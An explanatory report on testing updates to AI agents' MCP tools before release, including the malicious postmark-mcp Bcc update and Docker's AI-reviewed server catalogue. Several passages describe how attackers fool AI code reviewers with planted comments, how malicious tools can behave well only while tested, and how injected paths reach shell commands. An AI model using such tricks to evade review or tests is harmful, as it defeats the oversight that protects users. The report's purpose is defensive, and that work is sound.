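# Testing updates to AI agents' tools before release

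## How updates reach an agent's tools, and what a pre-release check consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, often over many steps and with little supervision. An agent tool is any software that the agent can call to read data or to act. Examples include a connector to a company's email, a package of instructions for preparing invoices, and an extension to a code editor. The people who write these tools often don't know the people who use them, and they keep changing the tools after installation. Testing an update before release means running the changed tool where it can do no harm, on work that resembles the real work, before any live agent depends on it. Software teams have long tested ordinary programs this way, but agents complicate the testing because part of what an update changes is text that the model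 acts on.

### How an agent uses a tool

Agents usually connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) divides the system into a host (the application that the user sees, which runs the model), a client inside the host that carries the messages, and an MCP server, the program that offers the tools and runs them. The host may start the server as a program on the user's machine, or connect over the web to one that a provider runs.

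Suppose a user asks an agent to create a code repository on GitHub. The client requests a list of available functions from the server, which returns a tool definition for each one. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition includes a name, a schema of the inputs the function accepts, and usually a plain-language description. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, next to the user's request. The model picks create_repository and writes a call consisting of that name and some arguments. The server then runs its own code using the credential the user gave it, so the request looks to GitHub as if it came from the user. The result goes back into the model's context and affects what the model does next.

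The model receives only the tool's definition and the results of its calls, never the server's code, and its calls don't identify the version of the server that will run them. Errico and colleagues note that popular hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor start local servers without a sandbox by default, which gives those servers access to the user's files, network and stored passwords as well as the one account whose credential they need.

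Agent tools include skills as well as servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Plugins for coding agents commonly bundle skills with MCP servers, so one update can replace both.

### What an update can change

An update can change a tool's code, its dependencies, its definition, the permissions it asks for, or a remote service behind it.

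An update can change what a tool does without changing the definition shown to the model. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared how official releases of several servers behaved. The November and December 2025 versions of the reference Git server show the model the same relevant definition, but when given one particular argument, the older version created a file and the newer one rejected the call. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database connector, altered data in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. Both updates were fixes, and a reviewer who compared only the definitions would have missed them.

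A tool's dependencies, the packages its code relies on, can change even when the tool's author has published nothing, because a fresh installation may pick up a newer release of one of them. A version pin fixes only the release of the tool itself. Only a lock file also fixes the dependencies, by listing the exact version and usually the cryptographic hash of every package the tool relies on, directly or indirectly.

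Tool definitions change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 past versions and found that by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. A reworded description can change when the model calls a tool even if the code is the same, so *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) recommends reviewing servers as "semantic dependencies" as well as software packages. A changed default can matter more than new wording. In Kim and Kang's comparison, when a call left out the visibility field, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server created a public repository, while version 1.4.0 created a private one.

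A new version can widen a tool's permissions by requesting more access to an account or by adding a function that uses access the user has already granted. Errico and colleagues give the example of a remote server that adds a function for deleting repositories. They write that almost all hosts enable such additions without prompting the user.

Finally, the program on the user's machine may do little more than pass requests to a remote service, which can change while the program stays identical.

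### The routes by which updates arrive

Many local servers start through a package launcher such as npx, which fetches a package from a public registry and runs it. If the command does not specify a version, the launcher may fetch the newest one, though it may use a stored copy for a while first. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined public GitHub repositories containing configuration for coding agents. Of the 1,063 assembled setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% did not fix the version of at least one package. Their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling, so the rate inside companies could be quite different.

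Marketplaces deliver plugins and can update them automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has automatic updates on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. Anthropic's community marketplace ties each plugin to a specific commit, a recorded state of the source code. In August 2026, GitHub gave administrators a similar setting for Copilot and Visual Studio Code that automatically updates installed plugins across an organisation (*Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces*, 2026). Automatic updates save administrators work, but they also remove the delay in which someone could test the new version.

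The public MCP registry is the official catalogue that tells clients where to find servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in it. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which are less troubling than the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name. The registry does not record tool definitions, so nobody can tell from it whether those changed.

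The provider of a remote server can update it directly, without delivering anything to users. The specification allows the list of tools to change over time. If a server has declared support for change notices, the specification recommends but does not require that it send them, and only to clients that have subscribed. Under the revision that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project completed in July, clients may also keep an old list for a period that the server sets. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, notes that MCP gives a client no built-in way to verify that a tool is still the one the user approved.

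### Malicious updates and faulty ones

Some of these changes are attacks. In September 2025, for example, an update to the unofficial email server postmark-mcp began copying users' messages to an attacker. Security writers call it a "rug pull" when an author gains trust with a harmless tool and then makes it harmful. More often, an update is faulty. A file may be missing from the package and the server does not start, or the model may misuse a new parameter, so the agent books the wrong train.

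Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 working servers, imitating changes that real developers had made to theirs, then gave agents 201 tasks on the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The updates were simulated and newer models have since replaced both, so the results suggest only that harmless-looking edits can break an agent's work.

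It is uncertain how common malicious updates are. Kraishan's scanner found no overt hidden instructions in the 14,353 servers whose source code it could read, but it would have missed disguised ones. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves between hosts were routine migrations, but says neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The main difference for a tester is that an attack can be concealed. Testers will usually notice a fault if they run the task it breaks, but an attacker can write a tool that behaves well until the test is over. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence against an attack than against a fault.

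### The check, step by step

A check that takes both kinds seriously has eight steps.

1. Fix the candidate. The candidate version is the updated tool under test, and the baseline version is the approved one now in use. Testers record the candidate's exact release or commit, its lock file and its tool definitions, so that users later install what the testers examined; a remote server offers no such hold, because its provider can replace it the next day.

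2. Isolate it. The candidate runs in a test environment, typically a container or virtual machine, with no route to live systems and no passwords inherited from the machine underneath. Errico and colleagues recommend a read-only file system and a short list of permitted network addresses for every MCP server, and both settings suit a test as well.

3. Give it a test identity. This is an account made for testing, with limited rights and invented data. The rights need some thought, since the specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different authorisation, and an account with too few rights may never see the function that changed.

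4. Run the representative task set on baseline and candidate. These are fixed agent tasks that resemble live use in kind, frequency and data, and running them on both versions matters because agents vary from one run to the next, so that a failure may have nothing to do with the update. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of faults and their repairs, adds some duller items that are easy to forget: cancellation, shutdown, and the example configurations that users copy.

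5. Inspect outbound traffic. Testers record every address that the tool contacts and, where they can decrypt it, what the tool sends there. The same record for the baseline shows which contacts are new.

6. Decide. A reviewer compares the observed differences with what the author announced, and an unexplained new destination or permission is reason to refuse even if every task succeeded. Waiting has a price too: anyone who held back DBHub's repair kept a read-only mode that could write.

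7. Release in stages. A few users receive the new version first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. Each user should stay on one version, because when Kim and Kang mixed old and new GitHub servers behind one address, calls written for the new version sometimes reached the old one and asked for public repositories.

8. Keep a way back. Rollback means returning to the last approved version, which requires that somebody has kept it, with its lock file. Calls already waiting need to be cancelled or written afresh: in another of Kim and Kang's trials, a return from 1.4 to 1.3 turned every held request for a private repository into a request for a public one.

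### What official bodies ask for

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends testing agent behaviour in sandboxes before production, restricting agents to an allow list of approved tools and versions, deploying in phases, and using versioning with a way to roll back.

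Each of these resembles a step in the check above, but tests the agent. The sandbox is part of red teaming, where testers look for loopholes and unintended behaviour in the agent as a whole. The phases give the agent more access and autonomy as the organisation comes to trust it. Rollback returns the system to "known-good agent behaviours" after unpredictable conduct, whatever the cause. The allow list is the most relevant to updates, because it names versions and the agencies want them "regularly verified as secure", but they do not explain how to verify a version. Elsewhere they advise evaluating agents under changing conditions, including changes in tools, which could cover a comparison of old and new versions but does not describe one. They also want third-party components to be up to date before inclusion, but do not say how an organisation should weigh that against the time a test takes.

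The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security sheet from the same month, describes the problem of updates more clearly. Under the heading of poor approval workflows, it warns that an MCP server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval. Users frequently do not learn of the change, whether it is malicious or benevolent. As a result, the agency writes, "a previously benign and approved AI service could later access sensitive resources" without triggering a review.

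The NSA's recommendations are mostly for systems in operation. It advises organisations to sandbox tools, send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy, log every call and keep an inventory of versions and patches. These measures would also work in a test environment. The NSA also recommends the strictest available code audit for MCP servers, "particularly when evaluating newer integrations", which suggests a focus on first adoption more than on later updates. The guidance does not describe running a candidate version beside a baseline, or specify what result should stop a release.

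Errico and colleagues propose that an organisation keep a private registry of pinned servers, where "any update repeats the full vetting process before rollout". Their vetting process consists of code review, dependency analysis, scans for malware and exposed secrets, and checks on policy and licensing. It does not include giving the new version to an agent and watching what happens.

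## The postmark-mcp update of September 2025: what a test email could have revealed

Postmark, a service run by the software company ActiveCampaign, sends emails such as receipts and password resets for other programs. In 2025 its developers wrote an MCP server that lets agents send email through Postmark, and put the code on GitHub. They did not put it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025 an npm user called phanpak uploaded a copy there under the same name, postmark-mcp. Two days later phanpak released version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) described as a replica of the original apart from one added line. That line added phan@giftshop.club as a blind copy (Bcc) recipient, hidden from the other recipients, to the emails that agents sent.

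Koi, a security company whose software watches packages for changes in behaviour, disclosed the update on 25 September and called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its researchers wrote to the publisher, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. Packages that users had already installed kept working and kept sending the blind copies. Postmark denied any involvement and told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. By 26 September, the public database OSV had an entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), that marks every version from 1.0.16 onward as malicious.

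The number of emails phanpak received is unknown. Koi published an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which it labelled a guess. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these 300 downloads represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a count, and downloads are a poor proxy for organisations because repeat downloads by the same developer or automated build add to the total. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* applies the 20% to 15,000 users, ten times Koi's base, but still arrives at 300 organisations.

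### Fifteen versions in two days

All the harmless versions of postmark-mcp came out within about two days, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), which dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18, the last, to 17 September. Listings by another security company, ReversingLabs, also suggest a short interval. Its *postmark-mcp* entry for version 1.0.9 gives that version's age as 14 days, and its entry for 1.0.18 gives 12. These dates do not fit well with Koi's account of a slow betrayal. Koi says that the tool worked flawlessly for fifteen versions, that developers recommended it to their teams, and that it became part of their daily work. Koi also warns that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious.

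Two days is hardly long enough to earn a reputation, so most of the trust must have come from Postmark's name and from code that Postmark's staff had written. The copy still listed Jabal Torres, the Postmark employee who created the original, as its author. A long list of version numbers is weak evidence of a track record, because anyone can publish several releases in an afternoon.

The dates also matter for testing. Someone who installed the package before version 1.0.16 appeared had a harmless baseline version, and could have compared the candidate with it. Anyone who first installed it in the eight or so days after that probably received the copying version at once. For them nothing had changed, and a comparison of old and new would have required fetching an older release that they had never used. What they could have had instead is a plain expectation, written down before any run: the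 agent sends one email to one person, so one person receives it. (They could also have asked Postmark whether the package was its own, or waited two weeks before installing it, by which time it was gone.)

### Destinations and contents

The two halves of outbound-traffic inspection, destinations and contents, need different equipment and miss different things.

A destination check compares the hosts that the baseline and the candidate contact while doing the same tasks. Before a program connects to a host by name, it normally asks a DNS server for the host's numeric address, so a log of these requests provides a list of hosts. A program that already has the address can skip this lookup, so testers can also close every route out of the test environment except a proxy, an intermediate program that passes connections on, and read its log too. They can also block every host that isn't on an allow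 list. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* recommends combining a separate network space for the agent, a list of permitted destinations, and a DNS server that answers only for permitted names.

This takes little work. The tester does not have to alter the tool, and encryption doesn't interfere because the proxy needs only the host's name. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox already works like this, with the agent reaching the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox and the user having to confirm each new domain. Most of the work is sorting out false alarms. The postmark-mcp server, for instance, accepts web addresses for attachments and downloads the files itself, so a test email with such an attachment makes it contact whichever host stores the file. Using the same attachment in both runs removes that difference.

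A destination check misses anything a tool sends to a host it is supposed to contact. Anthropic's documentation notes that the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox decides what to allow by the requested hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. Docker similarly warns that if the network filter in its agent sandboxes allows github.com, it also allows content that strangers have put there, which an agent could use to send data out. An attacker with an account on a service the victim already uses could receive data there without needing a new host.

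A content check examines the request itself. Almost all of this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, so an ordinary proxy can forward it but not read it. The free program mitmproxy can read it by impersonating the remote service to the tool and the tool to the remote service, and decrypting what passes between them. The tool would normally refuse the connection, because no authority it trusts has signed mitmproxy's certificate. The tester therefore has to make the tool trust a certificate authority that mitmproxy creates when it first starts.

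That is fiddly work. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives separate instructions for different programs, and Node.js, which runs postmark-mcp, by default uses its own list of certificate authorities rather than the operating system's. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, which is called certificate pinning. Decryption then fails whatever the tester installs, according to the documentation of Proxymate, a small proxy for the Mac. A decrypting proxy also records secrets, including the account token that every request to Postmark carries in a header. This is one more reason to test with a token whose loss would not matter.

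The other way to check the contents of requests is to read the provider's log. Postmark has to decrypt each request to act on it, and it records what it was asked to send. The tester needs access to the account but no certificates. The log covers only traffic to Postmark, so it works best alongside a destination check, which would reveal any other host the tool contacted.

### One test email

The full code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published, shows which of these checks the update needed. When an agent calls the function sendEmail, the server builds a record containing the sender, recipient, subject and text, plus a Bcc field set to phanpak's address, which is written directly into the code. The server then passes the record to the ordinary sending function in Postmark's own library. Postmark's *Email API* lists Bcc beside To and Cc as a normal field in a request to send email.

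So the tool made one request, to the host it had always used, and Postmark's servers delivered the extra copy. Koi describes emails going to the developer's "personal server" and labels giftshop.club a command-and-control server, a machine attackers use to direct malware, but nothing in the published code connects to it. Comparing the hosts contacted by the old and new versions would have revealed no new host, only api.postmarkapp.com. Snyk's advice to block giftshop.club at the edge of the network would not have stopped the copying, because the copies left from Postmark's network, not the user's. Snyk's advice to search the email logs was sound.

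The agent had no way to notice the blind copy. The server's reply to the agent contains only a success message, a message number, the recipient and the subject. Even Postmark's reply to the server repeats the To address and leaves out the Bcc. The tool definition has inputs for the recipient, subject, text, attachments and a few other things, but none for a blind copy. No legitimate task can therefore produce one, so a tester can treat any address in the Bcc field as a fault, whatever the email is about.

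Suppose a tester creates a Postmark account for testing, gives its token to the server, and tells the agent to send a payment reminder to anna@example.org. The tester does this once with version 1.0.15 and once with the candidate. Each time, the agent reports success and a message number. The tester then looks up that number in Postmark's log, without going through the tool under test. Postmark's *Messages API* returns separate fields for To, Cc and Bcc, along with a combined list of recipients. Snyk's code and Postmark's documentation together predict this result:

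| What the tester compares | Expected, and seen with 1.0.15 | With 1.0.16 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Host contacted | api.postmarkapp.com | api.postmarkapp.com |
| Reply to the agent | Success; To: anna@example.org | Success; To: anna@example.org |
| Messages in the log | 1 | 1 |
| To | anna@example.org | anna@example.org |
| Cc | empty | empty |
| Bcc | empty | phan@giftshop.club |
| All recipients | anna@example.org | anna@example.org, phan@giftshop.club |

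Only the last two rows differ. The message count stays the same because Postmark counts an email to several people as one message, so a tester who checked only that one request had produced one email would have approved the update. Looking in Anna's inbox would not have helped either, because a blind copy does not appear in an email's headers. The testing service Mailtrap warns in *Email Headers and Bcc* that this makes blind copies especially hard to test.

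The test email would also have had to use the right function. In the code that Snyk published, only sendEmail contains the Bcc line, although Koi wrote that the package copied "every email". The server's second function, sendEmailWithTemplate, sends messages based on a stored layout and adds no copy. This version would not have leaked email from a company whose agents used only templates, but a tester who tried only templates would have missed the copying. A set of test tasks therefore needs at least one task for each function that can send data out.

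Knowing which version is running also takes some care. The code reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, and the package file that Snyk reproduces for version 1.0.18 lists 1.0.14. A tester who trusted either label could have confused the baseline with the candidate. It is safer to record the release number requested from npm and the hash of the downloaded files.

People who learned of the attack afterwards could use the same log to find copied emails. Postmark keeps messages for 45 days by default, and customers can choose a period between 7 and 365 days. Under the default setting, a user who read Koi's report in late September could still find the first copied email from the 17th, but by early November it would have expired.

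Requests from Postmark's official server, which now has its own npm package, have since become easier to identify in these logs. Postmark reports that they are recognisable as the server's own from version 2.0.0, and that version 2.1.0 added the connecting client's name and version, plus a label the operator can set. A tester could use different labels to tell the baseline and candidate runs apart. Postmark's developers also send real emails from a live account before they publish a release. A test like that will reveal a stray copy if somebody reads back the list of recipients. Otherwise, it shows only that email still works.

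### What the test account lets the tester see

All of this assumes that the test account keeps a readable log, and one of Postmark's test options does not. Developers can use a special token, POSTMARK_API_TEST, to check whether Postmark considers a request valid without delivering anything. Nagele writes in *Handling email in your test environment* that this method "will not allow you to inspect the messages". A request with a hidden Bcc is valid, so the candidate would get the same approval as the baseline, and the tester would need a decrypting proxy to see the extra address. The postmark-mcp server also requests account settings from Postmark when it starts, and shuts down if that request fails. If Postmark does not accept the test token for settings, the test ends before any email is sent.

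Sandbox servers suit the purpose better. A Postmark "server" is a separate part of an account with its own token, and the customer chooses whether it is live or a sandbox when creating it. Postmark's *Server sandbox mode* explains that a sandbox server processes messages as usual but never delivers them, though they appear as delivered on the website and in the API. The tester can therefore see the hidden recipient without any email reaching phanpak. The only charge is that these messages count towards the customer's monthly volume.

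A live account records the same fields but also sends the copy of the test email to the attacker, who may then work out that someone is testing.

Another option needs no log. According to Postmark's *How does the account approval process work?*, a new account can send only to the customer's own domains until Postmark's staff approve it. Postmark returns error 412 if any recipient's address has a different domain from the sender's. In such an account, a test email from one colleague to another should go through with version 1.0.15 and fail with version 1.0.16, which adds a recipient nobody asked for. The error would puzzle the tester, since the only address in the request to the agent was a permitted one, and would give them a reason to investigate. An organisation could deliberately leave one account unapproved for such tests. This would catch a copy to any outside address, but it would also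 rule out testing on ordinary outside recipients.

A more careful attacker could have defeated the sandbox. The settings that the server requests at startup show whether it is connected to a live server or a sandbox, and one more line of code, which Phanpak did not add, could have left out the blind copy in a sandbox. The restriction on unapproved accounts would also be a weaker defence against such an attacker than it seems, because code that copies emails only after a successful outside delivery would never copy any from such an account.

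### Reading the line instead

One could object that all this equipment is excessive for one line of code. The line contained a stranger's email address beside the word Bcc, and someone comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have spotted the problem in about a minute. Woollacott's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* relays advice to review the source code of MCP servers and check every update for changes.

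For this update the objection is right. ReversingLabs found that the package declared no source repository, so there was no linked history of changes, but npm has a command that prints the differences between two published versions. Reading those differences would have been quicker than creating an account, running two versions and querying a log. It would have required no test identity, and it would have caught the line even if the agent's tasks never called sendEmail.

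The gap between reading the code and running the email test narrows when the effort is spread over many updates. Phanpak published several releases a day, and a reader would have had to check each one equally carefully, whereas the email test, once set up, can be rerun on each release with almost no extra effort. Few updates are one line long. The Bcc could as easily have arrived in a change of two thousand lines, or in disguised code that assembles the address from fragments, and the recipient list would have looked exactly the same. It could also have come from a dependency. The package's five dependencies all had open version ranges, so someone who compared only the two versions of postmark-mcp would have seen no change. With a remote server, the user has no code to read but can still check the provider's log.

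Automatic scanning takes less work than manual review, but it did little here before the attack became public. Snyk recommends its own scanner, mcp-scan, which looks for manipulation in prompts and definitions, but concedes that this attack was in the code. The ages in ReversingLabs' listings suggest that it applied its malware label on about 26 September, the day after Koi's report. Koi says that its own engine, which it sells, caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 appeared, but the public warning came eight days after that release.

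Reading an update's code can reveal behaviour that test emails don't trigger, however many are sent. If phanpak had copied only messages containing the word "password", a payment reminder to Anna would have gone only to Anna, in the sandbox and everywhere else, but the condition would still have been in the code, next to the address receiving the copies. For a short update to a local tool, it therefore makes sense to read the changes before sending the test email. A company with nobody to read them can rely on a catalogue whose maintainers review updates.

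## Docker's MCP catalogue: reviewing each update before it is published

Docker, whose software many developers use to run programs in containers, publishes a catalogue of more than 300 MCP servers. According to Docker's documentation, some run remotely on their providers' machines, and the rest run on the user's machine from builds that Docker makes and signs itself. Users of a local server therefore receive Docker's build of the source code rather than the author's latest npm upload, and Docker can examine each update first. In *Securing the Docker MCP Catalog*, published on 3 December 2025, Docker (2025) explained how it reviews updates.

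### From a new commit to a published update

Docker builds the catalogue from a registry with one configuration file for each server. Every local server's file must now give the hash of a Git commit, and automated checks reject files without one. Git calculates the hash from the code, so changing the code changes the hash. By contrast, a branch name refers to whatever code is on the branch at build time, and anyone who controls the repository can delete a tag such as v1.2 and recreate it on different code. Docker also copies the hash into the container image's metadata, where users can look up which source their copy came from.

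A fixed commit goes out of date, so an automated job checks the servers' source repositories for newer commits every night. When it finds one, it puts the new hash into the registry file and opens a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can discuss and accept or reject. Each server has its own pull request, so a doubtful update to one doesn't have to delay the others. Because the job looks for newer commits, not releases, an update could include unreleased work.

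The pull request starts a review by two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They read the changes between the old commit and the new one, write a report, and attach labels such as "security-risk:high". New local servers also get an AI review. A maintainer then decides whether to accept the change.

Obot's *MCP Server Supply Chain Security* describes a similar routine, with a daily check and a pull request for each new version, but recommends scanning the finished image instead of the source. The build adds packages that are not in the server's repository. Docker's agents read the repository, so a dependency that changes while the server's version stays pinned could enter the image without appearing in the diff they reviewed.

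### Why Docker does not trust the reviewer

A language model that reads code also reads the comments, file names and text inside it, where an attacker can put instructions. A comment might claim that a security team has already approved the function below it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that such a comment could make an agent approve a change it should block, and that no known defence fully solves the problem.

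Besides giving wrong verdicts, reviewing agents could expose credentials, because they often run inside the automated system that builds and publishes software. Microsoft (2026) points out that the machine doing this work may hold a repository token, cloud credentials and the keys for publishing packages. An attacker who took control of the reviewer could steal them.

Docker therefore treats the reviewing agent as untrusted software and runs it in an isolated container. The agent receives a temporary copy of the source code that it can read but not change. Otherwise, it could alter a script that somebody later runs outside the container. The agent can write to only one directory. When it finishes, a separate program takes two files with fixed names from that directory, the report and a list of labels, and deletes everything else.

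The agent's container has no direct internet access, but its language model runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers and requires an API key. The agent therefore sends its requests to a small proxy on a separate network. The proxy adds the key and forwards the requests to the provider. Because the agent never has the key, no comment in the code can trick it into copying the key into its report.

These measures protect Docker's secrets and systems, but they can't stop the agent from reaching the wrong verdict. An agent that believes a false comment will put the wrong label in its list of labels, which is one of the two files that leave the container. Docker's remaining defences are the maintainer and, possibly, the second agent. Docker does not explain whether both agents read every update or what happens if they disagree. *The End of Code Review* recommends requiring several independent agents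 to agree, partly because, even without a false comment, a model that is unsure may approve a change without saying so, as a human reviewer usually would.

Docker has published a working example of its reviewer, but the version it uses is in a private repository and has additional isolation. This makes it harder for attackers to test attacks on the real reviewer, but it also prevents outside researchers from measuring its accuracy.

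### What stops an update

The agents grade the risks they find, and the grade decides the result of the automated check:

| Grade | Result | Can a maintainer merge the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Failed check | No |
| High or medium | Neutral warning | Yes |
| Low or informational | Pass | Yes |

A high-risk finding does not block an update by itself. In December 2025 this mattered little, because Docker's staff were reading the reports themselves. They had asked the agents to be "extra pedantic" and were still adjusting the criteria. But Docker aims to approve and merge most updates automatically. An attacker would try to get a low-risk rating, and at least for updates with that rating, there would no longer be a person who might notice that a comment had fooled the agent.

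Docker published the beginning of one report, on a 23-commit update to the toolkit that lets agents use the payment company Stripe. Stripe's developers had moved the tools into a new folder, deleted evaluation code, and added packages for metering language model use and for working with model providers. They had also updated dependencies for security reasons and tightened the permissions of their automated GitHub workflows. The agent rated the overall risk as medium, so under Docker's rule the update would receive a warning, but a maintainer could still merge it.

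Much of this is routine maintenance. Moving a folder can change thousands of lines without changing what the program does, and the workflow permissions affect Stripe's own build system, not the user's computer. The new packages deserve more attention because code that measures usage has to record it and may send the record somewhere. The published extract ends before the individual findings, so it doesn't show which of them led to the medium rating.

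### Results so far

By the time of the announcement, the agents had found several real problems in MCP servers and in the software behind Docker Hardened Images, a separate range of security-focused container images. Docker described them as logic errors with security implications and said that none was malicious. It did not say how many updates the agents had reviewed or how many of their warnings were wrong. It promised a follow-up post with details but does not seem to have published one in the year since.

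In October, Docker (2025) had already described one of the finds from the Hardened Images. An automated job had proposed a routine update to nginx-exporter, a program that reports statistics from the nginx web server. The AI reviewer noticed that a condition in the new code was reversed and stopped the update from merging automatically. A Docker engineer then reproduced the fault and sent a correction to the project, and Docker shipped the corrected version to its customers. According to Docker, ordinary AI coding assistants had not spotted the error. Docker sells the images and chose this single success to describe, so we can't tell from it how often the reviewer misses something.

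The changes Docker announced in 2026 mostly concern how organisations receive servers. In May, Docker's *Custom MCP Catalogs and Profiles* (2026) announced that custom catalogues were generally available. These let a company choose which servers, and which versions, its staff may run. A company could therefore run its own tests on an update Docker has published before adding it to its own catalogue.

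Reviewing server code could not have caught a flaw that became public in June, because the flaw was in the MCP Gateway, Docker's program for starting these servers. The gateway read a label attached to each container image and used the text in the command that started the container. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) explains that a malicious label could add its own arguments to that command, giving an attacker access to the whole host machine. The attacker had to control an image that the victim named directly or that the victim's catalogue used. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) records that Docker received the report on 20 May and has since released a fix.

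### How accurate automated reviewers are

Docker has not published accuracy figures for its agents, but researchers have measured other automated reviewers of MCP servers. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on the same 100 servers, chosen at random from a collection of 10,121 to reflect its mix of languages and marketplaces. Analysts then tried to reproduce each reported flaw on a running server in an isolated virtual machine, and counted a report as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

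| Reviewer | How it works | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Searches code for risky patterns | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| Tencent's A.I.G | Uses a language model to analyse code | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | Compares code with tool descriptions | 2 | 0 |
| Plain language model | Reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| SCAN-MCP | Gives a model the relevant code for each tool, then filters its reports | 150 | 124 (83%) |

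SCAN-MCP is the researchers' own system. Some of the unconfirmed reports may be correct, because a missing login or storage service prevented a few of the trials. The plain language model, Grok-4-fast, is the closest of the five to Docker's arrangement, though Docker's agents can explore the code and newer models may do better. About half of the plain model's reports were right, and it found only 64 of the 168 confirmed flaws that it and SCAN-MCP found between them.

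False alarms and missed flaws are hard to reduce together. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it found 44 more real flaws, but the analysts had 369 more reports to check. Docker faces the same trade-off when it decides how strict its agents should be.

To measure properly how many flaws a scanner misses, researchers need servers whose flaws they already know. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, collected 130 servers in which text from an attacker could reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, without an adequate check. They added 130 servers in which two security experts had found no such flaw. Cisco's scanner, this time judging mainly from the tools' descriptions, flagged 35 of the flawed servers (missing 73.1%) and 32 of the sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 24.6%), so a warning from it was little evidence of a flaw. MCPSafetyScanner, which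 probes a running server without using its code as a guide, did worse, flagging more sound servers (56) than flawed ones (47).

The researchers' own system, VIPER-MCP, raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the 130 flawed servers. The comparison favours it, because VIPER-MCP had discovered 67 of those servers itself. All ten of its misses involved types of flaw that it does not check for, so they must come from the other 63. Its miss rate on those is about 16%, which is still far better than either rival's.

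Accuracy also depends on the kind of problem. Kraishan checked the scanner used in the registry census against 414 manual labels and found that 56% of its warnings were correct overall, compared with 93% of its warnings about unpinned dependencies. A missing version number is easy to recognise, but judging whether code is dangerous usually requires knowing what the rest of the program does.

All these tests concern accidental flaws. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test on 120 deliberately malicious servers, which a generator had assembled from a small set of harmful parts. The scanner mcp-scan detected only four. A second scanner, which uses a language model to read the source code and configuration files, reliably found malicious start-up commands and injected code but was weak on some other kinds of attack. Ready-made parts are probably easier to recognise than code an attacker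 has carefully disguised.

None of the four studies tested a review of the changes between two versions, which is what Docker's agents do for each update. The changes are shorter than a whole repository and focus the review on what is new, so the agents may do better than these figures suggest. But they can also miss a problem that depends on older code. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. If an update added the second tool to a server that already had the first, a reviewer of the changes would see only a harmless function for writing files. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations in their sample, and the last tool never caused the harm by itself. Docker says it also intends to have its agents review whole codebases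 regularly, which would give them a chance to find these combinations.

### What reading and running can each establish

Accidental flaws, like deliberately hidden conditions, can be easier to spot in the code than to trigger. Sun and colleagues examined a server called context-sync, which put a file path from the agent straight into a shell command. A path containing a quotation mark and a semicolon could therefore run any command an attacker chose. But when the researchers tried this through an agent, it kept rewriting the path into a harmless one before sending it to the server. The attack worked only after eight rounds of rewording, so a tester who tried it once or twice would have concluded that the server was safe.

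Docker's agents can also read a server's code without running it, which is safer as a first step. *When MCP Servers Attack* notes that mcp-scan has to start a server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

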